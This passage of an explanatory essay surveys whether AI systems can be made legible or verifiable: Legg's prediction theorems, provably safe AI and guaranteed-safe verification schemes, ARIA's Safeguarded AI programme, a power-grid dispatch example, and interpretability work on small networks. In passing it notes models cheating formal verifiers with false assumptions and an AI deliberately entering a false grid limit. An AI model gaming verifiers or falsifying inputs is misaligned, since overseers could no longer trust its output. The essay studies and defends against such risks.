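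Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost nothing but "fake knowledge". He proposed replacing every English name in the system with a random string of letters to see what it could still do. The chess machine would play exactly as before. Cyc might still count, but its rule linking "table" to "half" would link two meaningless strings, because nothing else in Cyc connected the word to tables. Hanson objected that scrambling every word a person spoke or heard would ruin that person's conversation too, and that conversation is a real ability, if a limited one.

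Language models support part of each position. Hanson was right about the amount of content, since a model's weights take up far more space than the code that runs them. But a short learning algorithm extracted that content from text, and Yudkowsky had insisted that knowledge was useless without such machinery behind it. The comparison with cities is weaker for an AI, because it could copy itself, rebuild the copy overnight and discard it if it didn't work, which nobody can do with a city. The AI would still need to know which changes were worth trying, and Hanson's point about details applies to that choice.

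### "Tires are usually black"

In a 2025 comment on Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes was puzzled by Yudkowsky's complaints about inscrutable networks and asked what the alternative was supposed to be. He described a dilemma, using the fact that "tires are usually black" as an example. If programmers write this fact into the source code, they must also write in everything else of that sort, with all the exceptions (some tires are white, and muddy ones are brown), and the code becomes too long and tangled for anyone to follow. If they don't, the source code must define a learning algorithm that finds out about tires by itself. That algorithm might be short and clear, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion weights that Yudkowsky considers inscrutable.

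Making the network smaller doesn't solve this problem. An adult knows about 20,000 words, so a model with only 175,000 numbers would have fewer than nine per word, and none left over to represent how the things those words refer to behave.

The second half of the dilemma has a gap. A learning algorithm could be simple and also record what it learned in readable form, for instance as one entry per concept, each with its evidence and its links to other entries. This was a reasonable hope before anyone knew how deep learning would turn out. Byrnes granted that learning might work in a more legible way, though he thought this had more to do with understanding why learning algorithms succeed than with how they store facts. The first half has a gap too. A very long program is unreadable as a whole, but each part may be easy to check, like an entry in a telephone directory. The parts become harder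 to check when they interact, and Cyc's makers faced this problem in a system that still knew far less than a person does.

Another defender of large networks, who writes under the name 1a3orn, argues in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) that language models are hard to understand because the text they predict covers so much. People write about everything that exists, has existed or could exist, and about things that couldn't. Any model that predicts such text well has to represent all of it, so its contents will be hard to understand whatever their form. 1a3orn therefore predicts that any machine-learning model that matches the perplexity of today's language models will also be very hard to interpret at first. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next words.)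 The prediction has not been disproved, since no one has yet built a readable model that predicts text nearly as well, but few people have seriously tried.

1a3orn also asks what a world would look like if intelligence required enormous numbers of simple connected units. Animals would get smarter by growing larger brains, even if this made births dangerous. Engineers would spend decades hand-designing programs for vision, speech and translation, and then simple networks would outperform those programs within a few years. Our world fits this description, though 1a3orn says this isn't proof. Evolution improves brains through small changes that must each be useful, and human programmers can keep only a few things in mind at once. Their failure to find another kind of design is weaker evidence about what an engineer without either limitation could find.

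An example in the same essay points the other way. An astronomer in 1600 might have despaired of Tycho Brahe's endless tables of planetary positions, but Kepler found his laws in them. 1a3orn concludes that inscrutability lies in the observer. But Kepler's laws also replaced the tables, because six numbers are enough to describe a planet's orbit. If some of the information in a network has a structure that simple, an AI that found it could discard many of the weights. Much of the rest, such as which words rhyme or what colour tyres are, probably has no underlying law. So the essay gives a good reason to expect any capable system to be large, but no reason to think that its weights must stay opaque, and 1a3orn doesn't think so either.

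Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that a different kind of model would be no easier to read at the same size. His example is a well-known causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram seems clear because of its labels, but the mathematics doesn't use them. The same diagram could describe a season that affects room temperature and exercise, which affect sleep, which affects the next day's work. If the labels were random strings, working out what each node stands for would be the same job as working out what a unit in a neural network responds to. Yudkowsky applied this test to Cyc, and Wentworth uses it to show that people overestimate how well they understand logic and probability models too.

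Even with its labels scrambled, the diagram has only five nodes, and none of them directly affects more than two others. A person could investigate what a node means by changing it and watching the few effects that follow. In a large trained network, a unit typically affects thousands of others, and one concept may be spread over many units. A later review of Wentworth's essay argued that a method that solves a problem with five unlabelled parameters is plainly easier to interpret than one that needs 5,000. This advantage disappears, according to the review, when the methods need a trillion and a quadrillion parameters, because nobody can read either. The reviewer expected a probability model of the whole world to have billions of nodes, inferred from data by a program and without helpful names.

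### Legg's theorem

These arguments leave open whether somebody could write a short program that is good at predicting everything. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proved that in one precise sense nobody can. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considered endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some computer program can print. The complexity of a sequence ω, written K(ω), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A predictor is a program that reads the beginning of a sequence and guesses the next digit. It learns the sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. Legg gave his predictors unlimited time, memory and data, and proved that

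if a predictor p learns every sequence with K(ω) ≤ n, then K(p) > n − c,

where K(p) is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions as p, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on p or n. A predictor that can learn everything up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself.

The proof constructs a sequence ω that makes the predictor p wrong every time. Each digit of ω is the opposite of what p guesses after seeing the digits before it. If p first guesses 0 and after that always guesses a repeat of the last digit, for example, ω is 101010…. A program can print ω using only a copy of p and a few lines that flip each guess, so K(ω) < K(p) + c. If p learns every sequence of complexity n or less, ω can't be among them, so K(ω) > n. Therefore K(p) > n − c. Random guessing doesn't help much, because the sequence can always continue with whichever digit p is less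 likely to guess.

Legg's bound concerns length, and a long program can still have a clear design. For example, his paper shows that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits can learn every sequence up to complexity n. Nearly all of that length is a single number, the count of programs of at most n bits that print digits forever. The rest is a short routine that runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until that many have printed enough digits, then predicts the next digit using one that matches the sequence so far. There is no general method for calculating the number, but its meaning is easy to state, so the predictor is readable even though it is as complex as the theorem requires.

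The theorem also covers sequences that programs can print only extremely slowly, and its conclusion depends on including them. Another of Legg's results shows that one short, fixed predictor learns every sequence for which some program can print the first n digits in fewer than 2ⁿ steps once n is large enough. After seeing n digits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and predicts the next digit from the first program whose output matches the digits seen so far. After 100 digits this takes around 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps, so nobody could use it. But the result shows that only sequences that are practically impossible to compute require a complex predictor, and there is no reason to think that weather, prose or human behaviour is like that. If real AI systems have to be large, it is because they have limited time and data, and Legg's proof assumed unlimited amounts of both.

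Legg points out that a similar theorem holds when time is limited. For any fast predictor, there is a sequence on which it always fails, made by running the predictor's own code and flipping each digit it predicts. Flipping a digit takes almost no time, so the sequence is nearly as quick to produce as the predictions. A rival with a copy of an AI's program could exploit this, but the colour of tyres doesn't depend on what the AI predicts.

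People have drawn a similar mistaken conclusion from the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged equally over every possible problem. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) replaced the equal average with one that favours simple, structured problems, and found methods that do very well on all structured ones. Those methods are computable only in the limit, so engineers can't use them either, but the general impossibility no longer holds once simple problems are given more weight.

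Legg's second theorem has more to do with provable code. A formal system that proves only true statements can't prove, once n is large enough, that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, even though such predictors exist. If it could, a simple program could search all possible proofs, stop at the first one of this kind and output its predictor. That program would need only the rules of the formal system and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. The predictor would then have a description of roughly log₂ n bits, but by the first theorem it needs about n bits, which is a contradiction for large n. Legg put the limit at around n = 1,000 bits, or about 125 letters of text, for reasonable choices of formal system.

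So a self-improving AI could not find an extremely general learner by proving in advance that it was one. Legg concluded that beyond some point the development of such systems has to be mainly experimental. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to derive intelligence from first principles. But the AI in the older view needs to prove other things, such as that a successor keeps the AI's goals or never deletes a backup, and neither proof requires knowing how many sequences the successor can learn.

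### A short program that learns its way to noise

Wyeth accepts that someone might write a fairly short algorithm for intelligence, but he expects it would then learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. He calls the essay "intuitive speculation", and his reasons vary in strength.

Deep learning is one piece of evidence for this view, since simple training code produces very complicated networks. Another is a reading of Legg's theorem that counts a model's weights as part of the learner. The algorithm that trains a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, is simple, but people mostly care about how well the trained model picks up new patterns from the text in front of it. At that stage the learner is the algorithm together with its weights, which make it very complex. Wyeth also cites Blum's speedup theorem, which shows that some problems have no fastest program,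 because for every program that solves them there is another that is much faster. As one of his readers explained, the faster programs in the proof save time by looking up answers in a table that no general method could fill in. At least in these artificial cases, the faster programs contain more unexplained data.

His remaining reason is about compression. Any pattern in a description can be used to shorten it, so a description that can't get any shorter has no patterns left and is indistinguishable from random digits. If understanding something means compressing it, a mind that understood a great deal would look like white noise from the outside.

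But a compressed novel looks random only to people who lack the program that unpacks it. An AI that wanted to check itself could store its knowledge in a longer form with the patterns left in, if it had the extra storage and computing power. It would probably have to do some of this anyway, because knowledge compressed as much as possible can be very slow to use. Wyeth's argument therefore counts against a design that is both as compact as possible and readable. A checkable design could be many times larger than the network it replaced.

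Wyeth's conclusion about safety doesn't depend on any of this. He argues that even if researchers found a short and beautiful algorithm for intelligence, its shortness would give them little assurance about the system it grew into. A transformer in its first phase of training also has a clear objective, predicting the next word, but this doesn't settle what the trained model will try to do. He thinks safety has to come from what the algorithm optimises, so a complicated algorithm that optimised the same thing might be about as safe.

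### Restricting how a system is built

One reply to Byrnes's dilemma applies Yudkowsky's point about chip design to computer security, where engineers get provable programs by restricting how they write them. Programmers can be sure they didn't put a backdoor in a program they wrote, but it is very hard to show that a compiled program from the internet doesn't have one. On this view, researchers should ask whether there are restricted methods of building minds that produce only safe ones, and it would be a mistake to search for safety proofs about 175 billion numbers from ordinary training.

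The Collatz conjecture shows that even a simple procedure can be hard to prove things about. The procedure takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. Every starting number that anyone has tried eventually reaches 1, but mathematicians haven't proved that all of them do. A network could easily contain a procedure this hard to analyze, which a careful designer would leave out. The example has limits, because computers handle numbers of limited size and people have checked the conjecture up to 2⁷¹, so a program that starts from ordinary 64-bit numbers will never meet a counterexample.

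The reply describes what a checkable mind would need, but nobody knows how to produce a capable mind under those restrictions. Researchers have tried to make networks more readable, for example by forcing most of their weights to zero. Mild pressure leaves a network almost as hard to read as before, and strong pressure means training takes far more compute. Training works so well because the network can represent the world in whatever terms suit the data, which often aren't the terms people would choose.

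However, a restriction need not reduce capability if it matches how the world is. Sutton's essay includes an example, though he doesn't present it as one. The vision networks that replaced hand-built methods keep one piece of built-in knowledge, called convolution. They apply the same small pattern detector at every position in the image, since a cat looks much the same on the left as on the right. Connecting every point of a 100-by-100 image to every point of a layer of the same size would take 100 million weights, while a convolution with a 3-by-3 detector takes nine. The restricted network learns better and has far fewer weights to read. An AI that understood the structure of the world better than people do might find more restrictions like this. If it found enough of them, it could become more legible as it became more capable, at least for the parts of its knowledge that have such a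 structure.

### Legible goals and an opaque world-model

Some people who accept that an AI's knowledge will always be too large to read would settle for reading its goals. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has roughly the structure this requires, with one part that predicts what will happen and a separate part that picks the action with the highest expected reward. The predicting part could be a huge trained network, and the goals could be a few lines of code that somebody had checked. Much early work on AI safety assumed a similar division, in which a short, understandable decision procedure draws on a large body of learned facts.

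The division works well in Go. A program may judge positions with a network that no one understands, but a few lines of ordinary code can determine who has won, so the goal doesn't need to refer to anything inside the network. Human welfare is different because no short program can measure it. A goal such as "keep people safe" has to refer to people, and the AI's concept of a person lies somewhere in its opaque world-model. Whoever writes the goal must find that concept and make sure it is the right one. The model may not contain the right concept, or may contain one that matches the human concept in ordinary cases but differs in strange ones. An AI that pursued the goal hard enough would be likely to produce those strange cases.

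Present language models don't separate their knowledge from their ways of choosing. They learn both in the same training, and both are spread through the same weights. To give such a model a legible goal, somebody would first have to find whatever functions as its current goal and remove it without damaging the rest. Some people hope to make the task easier by choosing a more modest goal, such as accepting correction from its overseers, so that mistakes in the AI's other concepts could be fixed later. But the AI would still need an accurate concept of correction, which may be even harder to locate in a network than the concept of a person.

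An AI's behaviour depends on its beliefs as well as its goal, even when the goal is perfectly legible. An AI whose only goal, written in plain code, is to make paperclips might believe that everything it sees is a simulation, and that the people running the simulation will make real paperclips in return for some bizarre favour. It would then do the favour, and nobody who had read only the goal could have predicted that. Anyone who wanted to rely on such an AI would therefore have to be able to check at least some of its beliefs as well.

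## The view that AI would keep its weights and move part of its work into verified code

On the intermediate view, an advanced AI would keep its trained network as a source of ideas, but anything that acts in the world or has to be trusted would be an ordinary program with a proof attached. The network's output could then be checked even if nobody could read its goals or beliefs. AI systems already write programs for some exact tasks, though without the proofs. A language model that has to add up ten thousand invoices will often write and run a short script, because the script uses less computation and is more reliable than the model's own arithmetic. An AI would have the same reasons to use programs for other exact tasks, and it could do so without understanding its weights.

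Most defenders of this view present it as a plan for human developers and make no forecast of what an AI would choose.

### Running the program instead of the network

In their manifesto *Provably safe systems*, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Omohundro expected that the powerful systems people deploy would generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. In a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) compared the plan to the way people treat human experts. If the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio worked out a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to code it up, and they would then verify the code instead of putting him on board to steer.

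In this procedure, a person writes a specification, and a powerful network then writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. A small checker goes through the proof line by line, and the program runs only if every line follows from the rules. *Provably safe systems* proposes eventually building this last step into hardware, so that powerful chips would run only programs that come with a valid proof.

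The network can be mistaken or even hostile under this arrangement, because the checker rejects a faulty proof no matter who wrote it. Checking is also far easier than searching. If each step of a proof offered two choices, there would be 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possible proofs of 40 steps, but checking any one of them would take only 40 steps. The manifesto expresses the hope that AI will make the search easier by splitting long proofs into shorter ones. Two separate proofs of 20 steps would have only about two million candidates between them. The manifesto also cites a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that is about 300 lines of Python. A person can read that in an hour, and several people could write their own versions and compare the results.

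When Tegmark says that people need only the checker, he means that they don't have to trust the network, the code or the search for the proof. They still have to trust the specification, and the machine has to run the program as the proof assumes.

Some networks may be able to do a task but not write a program for it. For these, the manifesto proposes that a second AI study the trained network and extract the program. MIPS, a system from Tegmark's group, did this for a small network that had learned to add binary numbers. The authors expect little loss of performance in either case. They think neural networks excel at learning, because training can improve them in small steps, but have no special advantage once training ends.

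### How often the procedure works

Tegmark calls the procedure "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", where a model writes code from a description in ordinary language without a proof that the code is correct. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, measures how well language models do it. One task is to write a function that adds two binary numbers stored as lists of 0s and 1s. The specification requires that the output contain only 0s and 1s and that its value equal the sum of the two inputs. The model has to write both the function and a proof that it meets the specification. A script then looks for known ways of cheating, such as a line that tells the verifier to assume a false statement, from which anything can be proved. If the verifier rejects the answer, the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to five times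 on most tasks.

The researchers used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier; Verus, a verifier for the Rust language; and Lean, a system for writing formal proofs.

| System | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus/Rust | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

Tegmark quotes the higher figures in his talk. He also reports that the success rate on verification, an easier task in which the model is given the code and only has to complete the proof, rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. The 68% was the best single model's score on a set of Dafny programs in June 2024, while the 96% again combines several models. The fairer comparison is with the best single model in 2025, which scored 89%, still a large gain.

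Most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, and the success rate fell as solutions grew longer. The researchers inspected a sample of successful answers by hand and judged that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. So in roughly a quarter of these answers, the model had proved something other than what the task's author intended.

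Dafny's high score also fits poorly with the argument about 300 lines, because Dafny passes its proof obligations to an automatic solver, a large program that users have to trust as a whole. Lean produces explicit proofs that a much smaller program can check, but the models did worst in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that this is mostly because the models had been trained to use Lean for mathematics and not for code. If so, further training could close the gap.

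These tests used models from 2025, so the figures probably understate what the models of late 2026 can do. Researchers have also started to test larger jobs. The thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses the vericoding benchmark and Dalek Bench, in which a model must complete or repair Lean proofs inside an existing codebase. Tegmark says his group and its partners are verifying the messaging app Signal.

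### Whether smarter networks can export more of what they know

Tegmark points out that cats can't code, while people can write down a modest fraction of what they know. He conjectures that the fraction of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with its intelligence, so a network close to superintelligence would be very good at turning what it knows into provably safe code. If he is right, developers would have the least need to deploy the networks they found hardest to control.

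One way to make the conjecture testable is to count tasks:

extractable share = (tasks for which the network can write a program that does as well as the network) / (tasks the network can do).

The program would have to work without calling the network. The conjecture would gain support if increasingly capable models were given the same list of tasks and each could replace itself with such a program on more of them than the last. Rising vericoding scores support it only weakly, because somebody else wrote the specifications, and much of what a network has learned has no specification. It would count against the conjecture if newer models became much better at judging essays while their stand-alone programs for judging essays stayed poor. Human experience is mixed, since people have written down a great deal of physics but not how they recognise a friend's face. The comparison with cats may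 show only what language makes possible.

Even if the share of tasks that an AI can write programs for grows, the knowledge left in the weights could grow too. Suppose a network can do 100 tasks and write programs for 20 of them, and its successor can do 1,000 and write programs for 400. The share has doubled from 20% to 40%, but the number of tasks that only the network can do has risen from 80 to 600.

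*Provably safe systems* raises the possibility that an AI might need human-level general intelligence before it could turn its own tacit knowledge into code, since humans are the only species that can do this fairly well. Some researchers think waiting until then would be too late.

### Checking the output and keeping the network

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), whose 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, proposes a three-part scheme that doesn't require replacing the network. A world model describes mathematically what would happen if the AI took a given action. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI's output meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't. The AI can remain unreadable because nothing it proposes takes effect until the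 verifier has approved it.

Without a world model, a verifier can prove only how a program's outputs relate to its inputs. For example, it might prove that a controller never sets a generator's target output above 600 megawatts. Proving that no cable overheats also requires a description of the cables.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety each would provide. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody can read, through causal models audited by human experts, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete statement of everything people might want. The weakest verifiers run a few improvised tests. To give a strong guarantee, a verifier has to establish at least how much of the space of possibilities it has covered.

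An imperfect world model still gives a guarantee, but a weaker one, since small risks of error add up over many steps as they do over many rewrites. A controller that acts every five minutes takes 105,120 steps a year. If the model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each step, the guarantee for the year is about 90%. The scheme therefore includes a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens, and a simpler backup system that takes over when they disagree.

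People are the hardest part of the world to model. The authors doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that was both readable and highly accurate. They suggest that the world model list everything a person might do, without predicting what the person will do, and that the verifier require the plan to be safe in every case.

### What happened to the British programme

Dalrymple took this approach to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, where he directed a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme has £59 million, according to ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI*. It began in 2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could run safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

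In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI. In an interview published by ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had exceeded his expectations for a year and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. He thought he would probably have turned down every applicant. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for the team into tools for modelling and proof. Later it dropped a planned second round of projects in which AI would control physical systems, and made cybersecurity the main application. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became its director, with Dalrymple as an adviser.

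Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. ARIA adds that events have disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. A gatekeeper gives little protection if anyone can run an equally powerful model without one.

The programme runs until the end of 2027 and now aims to let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software. There is good evidence that such software can resist attack. In HACMS, an earlier American programme, verified components in real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, held up against expert attackers. But proving the components correct took a great deal of human labour, which ARIA hopes AI will supply. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water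 systems and air traffic control. These systems used to communicate over dedicated wires and now use the internet. The firewall would protect a power grid from intruders, but it would not settle whether an AI could safely run the grid under similar guarantees. The funding round that ARIA cancelled would have paid for more work on questions like that.

### An AI that runs a power grid

Deciding how much each power station should produce is called dispatch, and it suits verified code well. Suppose that a town needs 900 megawatts (MW) and has three power stations. Station A can produce up to 600 MW at £20 per megawatt-hour, B up to 500 MW at £50, and C up to 400 MW at £90. A's power reaches the town over a northern line that can carry 600 MW. A specification for the dispatch program needs four clauses:

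- total output equals demand;
- no station exceeds its maximum;
- no line carries more than its current limit;
- no other plan that meets the first three clauses costs less.

An AI could write a program for this calculation, prove that the program works for any number of stations and lines, and never use its neural network for it again.

Then an operator sends a message: "Go easy on the north line, crew might be out there till four." She may want the line to carry less power than usual, or to be switched off because people will be touching it. She may also be passing on a rumour that calls for no change. The network has to choose one of these readings and enter a limit for the line.

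| Reading of the message | Limit on the north line | A | B | C | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change needed | 600 MW | 600 | 300 | 0 | £27,000 |
| Reduce the load | 400 MW | 400 | 500 | 0 | £33,000 |
| Switch the line off | 0 MW | 0 | 500 | 400 | £61,000 |

The dispatch program's proof is valid in all three rows, but if the crew is about to touch the line, only the last plan is safe. A proof that the reading is correct would need an exact statement of what the operator meant, and the message doesn't contain one.

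The verifier could use the approach that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for human behaviour and demand a plan that respects the limit under every plausible reading. The last plan does, but it costs up to £34,000 an hour more until someone rings the operator. Someone or something would also have to list the plausible readings. The grid's owners could instead rule that only a standard form, with boxes for the line, the limit and the times, can change a limit. The AI would then draft the form and the operator would sign it. That would remove most of the ambiguity, but also some of the benefit of having an AI that understands ordinary messages.

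Some tasks fall between the dispatch rule and the operator's message because they are exact in principle but hard to prove anything about. One is keeping the grid stable in the seconds after a power station fails. Ammann writes that a direct proof that a neural controller can do this may be out of reach, and suggests using certificates. The best-known kind, a Lyapunov function, assigns a number to every state of the system. If the number falls at every step until the system reaches its resting state, the system must settle there, as a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl. A second network can search for such a function, and a small checker can confirm that it has the required property. The controller could then remain as learned weights, and people would still have a proof about what it does.

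### What stays in the weights

Tegmark expects that much of what stays in the weights will be harmless. In an earlier talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, he predicted that the vast majority of the roughly trillion parameters in a large language model store facts, and that researchers would learn to separate these from the much smaller part that holds algorithms. They would then need proofs only about the algorithms. A proof could show that a program correctly looks up the usual colour of tyres, but not that the stored colour is right or that the brown object in a photograph is a muddy tyre. Reading the operator's message takes the same kind of judgement as recognising the tyre, and it is hard to classify as either a stored fact or an algorithm that someone could write down separately.

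The sharpest criticism of the plan comes from *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a programmer who maintained the software-testing library Hypothesis. He would use verified software wherever it works better than a network, but he doubts that explicit programs will ever outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. Networks would therefore still do some of the work, and developers would still have to deal with the risks of using them. He also thinks that people can't keep an AI as a mere tool for long, because someone will turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and sending each answer to a robot.

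He objects that the world model in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* only moves the problem, since somebody must now show that the model matches reality. His example comes from *Provably safe systems*, which proposed that machines for making DNA should require a proof that each sequence is safe for humans. Biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, so nobody could write the world model for such a proof. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* extends the argument to physics, chemistry and biology in general. These sciences have nothing like a complete set of formal rules, and even with them, a prover would need more accurate data about the starting conditions than anyone could collect.

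One supporter of provable safety, commenting on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, accepted most of its specific points but drew a different conclusion. He expected much more powerful adversaries within a decade, and AI systems much better at mathematics. Better mathematics would make proofs easier to produce, but finding out what an unstudied gene does would still require experiments.

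Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered part of this objection. They wrote that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so others can challenge them. They also argued that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which means that sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. The first point is sound. The second shows that an accurate model could exist, but perhaps only inside the AI's own weights, where nobody can audit it.

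Dividing the work this way removes more risk in some jobs than in others. On the power grid, the neural network can no longer overload a line by miscalculating. It can still do harm by misreading a message or deliberately entering a false limit, but it makes only a few such entries a day, and people can review each one. Managing a company or planning scientific research involves far more judgements that have no specification, so most of the danger would remain in the network. The same is true of an AI that improves itself. It could prove that its new training program computes every weight update correctly, but its network would still decide what the successor, itself another set of weights, should learn.

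## How much of a trained network has been turned into readable programs

If researchers could turn a trained network itself into a readable program, judgements that have no specification would no longer have to come from weights that nobody can read. So far they have done this for very small networks that do exact tasks, and for parts of larger ones.

### Addition on a clock

The modular addition network from the forum dispute about efficiency is one of the best-understood examples. Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered it in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They trained a small transformer with more than 200,000 weights to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112, with sums wrapping around to 0 after 112, so that 70 + 60 gives 17. The network learned to compute the sum using trigonometry.

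It places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face. For some whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b in the same way. It then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)) and picks the highest-scoring one. The right answer scores 1 because its angle is zero or a whole number of turns.

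The network does this with five values of k at once, because with a single value some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer, so slightly inexact arithmetic could easily make the wrong answer score higher. But the same wrong answer scores −0.42 with k = 52. If all five values count equally, its total is about 1.4, against 5 for the right answer.

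A programmer would write this instead:

```python
s = a + b
if s >= 113:
    s = s - 113
```

On a processor, addition modulo 113 takes an addition, a comparison and a subtraction. This short routine and the trigonometric method agree on all 12,769 pairs of inputs, but only the trigonometric method describes how the network computes the answer. The short routine also wasn't derived from the weights, and anyone who knew the task could have written it without looking at the network. For a task that nobody can state, the program would have to come from the weights, so the trigonometric version better indicates what to expect.

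### Small recurrent networks

Nanda and colleagues did their analysis by hand. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the job for recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a running memory. At each step, such a network computes

new memory = f(old memory, next item)

output = g(new memory)

where the memory is a list of numbers and f and g are small neural networks. Their system, MIPS, starts by looking for the smallest network of this kind that does the task perfectly. The weights of that network still look random, partly because many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function. MIPS uses this freedom to pick a simpler set, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

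It then looks for discrete values in the memory. In a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 recorded memory states fell into four tight clusters. These represented the four combinations of two bits, the digit the network was about to write and the digit it had to carry. In other networks, the memory holds whole numbers that have been scaled and shifted. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are separated by multiples of 1.5, so they can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.

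Once every cluster has a label, f and g are tables, and MIPS searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce them. For binary addition, the table for the carry has eight rows, one for each combination of two input digits and an old carry. The new carry is 1 if at least two of these three are 1, and this single rule reproduces all eight rows.

It isn't known in advance which cluster stands for which combination of bits, so MIPS tries every assignment and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four, so this step can't be scaled up as it stands.

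Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks that take one or two lists of 10 or 20 whole numbers and return another list. It produced a perfectly accurate Python program for 32 of them. GPT-4 Turbo, the language model used for comparison, solved 30 when given examples of inputs and outputs. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, so together they solved 43. MIPS used no human code, so its programs came from what the networks had learned.

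MIPS failed on almost half of a set of small networks. All of these networks had made no mistakes in testing, since the researchers had dropped every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly. The method also relies on the network's memory having a discrete structure, which is natural when the task is about bits and whole numbers. A network that judges whether a review is positive may have no such structure.

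### Networks trained to become programs

A transformer is harder to convert because its parts all read from and add to the same list of numbers at each position in the text, and many quantities can overlap in that list. These parts are attention heads, which copy information from one position to another, and feed-forward layers, which process the information at each position separately.

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, avoided the overlap by restricting the network before training it. Its workspace holds separate named variables. Each head reads particular variables, selects one position by a matching rule and writes what it finds there to its own new variable. Each feed-forward layer is a lookup table. After training, a fixed procedure translates the whole network into Python.

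In one of the paper's examples, a program reads a sequence of letters and numbers and predicts which number follows a letter, based on what followed that letter earlier. One attention head copies to each position the symbol just before it. Another head finds a position where the copied symbol matches the current letter and returns the number there. A programmer can step through the program with an ordinary debugger.

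Gradient descent changes quantities a little at a time, but each head in such a network must read exactly one variable, so it can't move partway from one to another. During training, the network therefore uses blends of the possible choices, which the training program gradually sharpens until each is close to a single choice. Friedman and colleagues reported that the programs performed about as well as ordinary transformers of similar size on sorting, bracket matching and some simple language tasks. The method can't convert a network already trained without these restrictions, so it is a form of rebuilding.

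Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) tested the method more strictly in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*. Earlier studies had scored each symbol of an answer separately. Lee and colleagues also counted how often the whole answer was right, and chose the best of 240 trained models for each of nine tasks.

| Task | Symbols correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Counting how often each value occurs | 100% | 100% |
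| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Ranking values by frequency | 83% | 16% |
| Adding numbers of one or two digits | 75% | 3% |
| The same, with position hints | 92% | 40% |

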